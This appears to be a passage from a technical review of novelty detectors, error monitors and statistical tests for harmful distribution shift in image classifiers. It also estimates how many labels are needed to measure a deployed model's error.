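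Their main experiment simulates a perfect novelty detector, one that flags every unfamiliar image and no others. They paired three sets of ordinary images with nine unfamiliar sets each, containing new classes, altered images or adversarial images (ones changed on purpose to cause errors), and ran two networks on all 27 combinations. Even with new classes, the detector caught less than 93% of the network's errors in the median case, because the network also errs on ordinary images. With altered and adversarial images, it caught a smaller share and also discarded many correct answers. These shares depend on the mix of images. In the table above, a perfect detector catches 96% of the errors in the first row, 68% in the second and 30% in the third.

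Guérin and colleagues also compared six real detectors, and the results depended on whether they counted novel images caught or errors caught, so a detector chosen for spotting novelty may not be the best one for preventing mistakes. They tried a simple change to one detector, fitting it without the training images that the network misclassifies. The average share of errors it caught rose from 75% to 77%, with almost no loss of precision.

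Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that the usual detectors cannot meet their original aim of identifying inputs from outside the training distribution. Most of these detectors reuse a trained classifier. Some measure how far an input's features lie from those of the training inputs, and others measure how uncertain the classifier is about the label. Neither quantity is the probability that the input comes from a different distribution.

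A classifier learns only the features that separate its own classes, so an input from a new class may have features similar to those of familiar inputs. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs, whose features overlapped almost entirely with those of cats. A distance-based detector scored 0.537, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. They also tested detectors based on uncertainty, using a cut-off that accepted 95% of familiar images from ImageNet, a large photograph collection. On average over 14 networks, these detectors also accepted more than 60% of the unfamiliar images. Larger networks trained on more data did better, but the problem remained in the largest one they tested.

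The two criticisms conflict over some inputs. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, and networks are less certain about them. For Li and colleagues, flagging such a photograph is a mistake because it comes from the training distribution, but for Guérin and colleagues it is right whenever the network's answer is wrong. So uncertainty may be a poor measure of novelty but still help detect errors.

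Li and colleagues also point out that detecting a change in the inputs is a different goal from classifying the changed inputs correctly. A hospital would usually prefer a classifier that works on scans from a new machine to one that only flags them. Training a network to be uncertain on a collection of outliers made it better at detecting most kinds of new class, but lowered its accuracy by more than 10% on images of familiar classes in a new style.

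*Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), a survey that predates both papers, answers part of the criticism. It describes the main line of work as detecting new classes, but also defines the aim more broadly, as finding inputs to which a model "cannot or does not want to generalize". Under that definition, a brightened photograph that the classifier still recognises need not be detected, so discarding it is a fault of the detector rather than the aim. The definition does not help with errors on familiar inputs or explain how to identify, without labels, the inputs a model cannot handle.

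Some later work on monitors adopted the aim of detecting errors. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) judges a monitor by whether it rejects wrong predictions and accepts right ones, whatever distribution the inputs come from. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which deals with camera-based aircraft landing, calls novelty at best a rough proxy for error, but treats novelty monitoring and error monitoring as related tasks that can share many methods.

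*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) redefines a model's scope as the inputs that activate the meaningful internal features on which its predictions have been shown to rely. For any other input, the system should discard the prediction, even if the image looks normal and the output has high confidence. This test reflects the network's competence more closely than a distance between inputs does. But it is still computed from the input and the network, so it cannot detect that the right answer for a familiar scene has changed.

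### Tests for shifts that hurt

For a whole sample of inputs, the corresponding question is whether a detected change has raised the error. Rabanser and colleagues tested methods that check only whether source and target inputs have the same distribution. They reduced each image to a short list of numbers and compared those numbers between the source and target samples, allowing a 5% false alarm rate. The shifts were artificial changes to digits and small photographs, such as noise, rotation or missing classes. The best reduction used the label classifier's probabilities for each class. It detected 19% of the shifts from 10 target images, 47% from 100 and 79% from 10,000. A domain classifier detected 1%, 21% and 67% at the same sample sizes.

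Some of the detected changes did no harm. In COIL-100, a set of photographs of 100 objects taken from all sides, half of the viewing angles served as the source and the other half as the target. The tests detected the difference, but the classifier was as accurate as before. The tests also detected a difference between the standard training and test images of MNIST, where the sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right. A more sensitive test would detect more changes of this kind.

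Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, tie the alarm to the classifier in use. They adapt Rejectron, the abstention algorithm of Goldwasser and colleagues. Their test, the Detectron, works as follows:

1. Train a new classifier of the same type as the one in use. It should fit the training labels and contradict the classifier in use on the target inputs. Contradicting it on all of them counts for less than fitting one more training example.
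2. Remove the target inputs on which the two disagree and train another classifier on the rest, up to five in all. The disagreement rate is the share of target inputs removed.
3. Repeat the procedure 100 times on fresh source samples of the same size, and raise the alarm if the target's rate exceeds 95% of the rates from these runs.

For each input, a variant averages the class probabilities from the classifier in use and the new classifiers. It then computes the entropy of that average, which is high when the probabilities are spread over many classes. Finally, it compares the entropies of target and source inputs. The table gives the share of 100 target samples in which this variant and two plain tests detected the shift. The target sets are new CIFAR-10-style photographs, tissue images from other hospitals (Camelyon17) and heart-disease records from other health systems.

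| Test | CIFAR, 10 inputs | CIFAR, 50 | Tissue, 10 | Tissue, 50 | Heart, 10 | Heart, 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectron, variant | 35% | 92% | 97% | 100% | 45% | 100% |
| Label classifier's outputs | 7% | 12% | 16% | 87% | 13% | 46% |
| Domain classifier | 3% | 4% | 11% | 59% | 15% | 98% |

The test nearly always detected the shift from ten unlabelled tissue images. Accuracy fell in all three shifts, so these results show that the test finds harmful shifts quickly, but they don't show whether it ignores harmless ones. As in plain shift detection, its formal guarantee limits false alarms only when the data distribution hasn't changed at all.

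The Detectron's design gives reason to expect fewer alarms over harmless shifts. In the example with source inputs in [0.4, 0.6], it raises no alarm, for the same reason that Rejectron accepts the whole target, while a domain classifier would raise one. Like any score computed without target labels, the Detectron's cannot distinguish g from g′.

In a face data set, Ginsberg and colleagues found that the alarm went off quickly when a model trained on light-skinned celebrities received images of other people. If an operator responds by withholding the model, those people may get worse service, so Ginsberg and colleagues recommend collecting more varied data first. Marchant and colleagues proved that the test's training loss is not Bayes consistent, and their own loss gave the test more power.

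Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, measure harm directly, using labels that arrive after the predictions. The user chooses a tolerance, such as 5 percentage points. The procedure computes an upper confidence limit on the source error from held-out data and updates a lower confidence limit on the target error with each new labelled example. It raises the alarm when the lower limit exceeds the upper one by more than the tolerance. The probability of a false alarm is at most a chosen δ, however long the procedure runs. Ordinary confidence limits recomputed after every example do not give this guarantee, because each recomputation is another chance of a false alarm.

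Two of their simulated settings show why they ignore the size of a shift. Each has two classes with normally distributed inputs, and only the class frequencies change. In the first, the classes lie far apart and the share of positives falls from 70% to 30%. Half the L1 distance between the input distributions is 0.38, but the error of the best source classifier rises only from 2.1% to 3.0%. In the second, the classes overlap and the share of positives rises from 25% to 75%. Half the L1 distance is slightly smaller, at 0.34, but the error rises from 12.7% to 26.0%. If an increase in error of up to 5 percentage points is tolerated, only the second shift should trigger an alarm.

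They then applied the procedure to a network trained on clean MNIST digits, with a tolerance of 10 points. Of the corruptions tested, only shifting the digit within the image was consistently harmful, although to a person it is arguably the mildest. In a test on CIFAR-10 images with three degrees of artificial fog, only the densest fog was consistently harmful. The method in a follow-up paper, *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023), raises the alarm sooner, on average, for shifts that increase the loss more.

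### The price of labels

A direct estimate of the target error costs fewer labels than one might expect. Draw n target inputs at random, have someone label them, and count the classifier's errors. By Hoeffding's inequality, the observed error rate differs from the true one by t or more with probability at most 2e^(−2nt²). Setting this to 0.05 gives

n = ln(2/0.05) / (2t²)

For t = 0.05, n is 3.689/0.005, or about 738. The formula doesn't include divergence, λ, importance weights or any measure of the richness of H, so n is the same whether the target resembles the source or shares no inputs with it. It also holds if the labelling rule has changed.

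The 738 inputs must be a random sample of the target domain, and their labels must not be used to train or choose the classifier. The estimate goes out of date when the target changes again. An error margin of 1 point takes about 18,400 labels. These counts come from Hoeffding's inequality, which allows for the worst case, an error near 50%. If the true error is about 10%, the usual normal approximation gives a margin of 5 points with about 140 labels.

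Unlabelled inputs can further reduce the number of true labels needed to estimate a classifier's error on new data. In *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) use another model to label a large set of target inputs, and a few true labels to correct for its mistakes. Suppose the classifier's error is 8% on 10,000 inputs by the model's labels. On 200 inputs that people have also labelled, it is 9% by the model's labels and 12% by the true ones. The corrected estimate is 8 + (12 − 9) = 11%. If the two kinds of label differ on whether the classifier is wrong for 5% of inputs, the standard error is 1.6 points, compared with 2.3 points for the 200 true labels alone. The estimate is right on average however poor the model's labels are, but poor labels do little to reduce the number of true labels needed.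 Methods that use no true labels have to assume that the model's confidence is well calibrated, which Zhang and colleagues call difficult to validate.

A novelty score can help decide which inputs to label. Whether to defer the 300 novel inputs in the earlier example depends largely on whether the classifier errs on 10% of them or on 2%. Suppose someone labels 100 randomly chosen novel inputs and concludes that the error rate is 10% if the classifier gets six or more wrong, and 2% otherwise. The chance of reaching the wrong conclusion is about 2% if the true rate is 2%, and about 6% if it is 10%.
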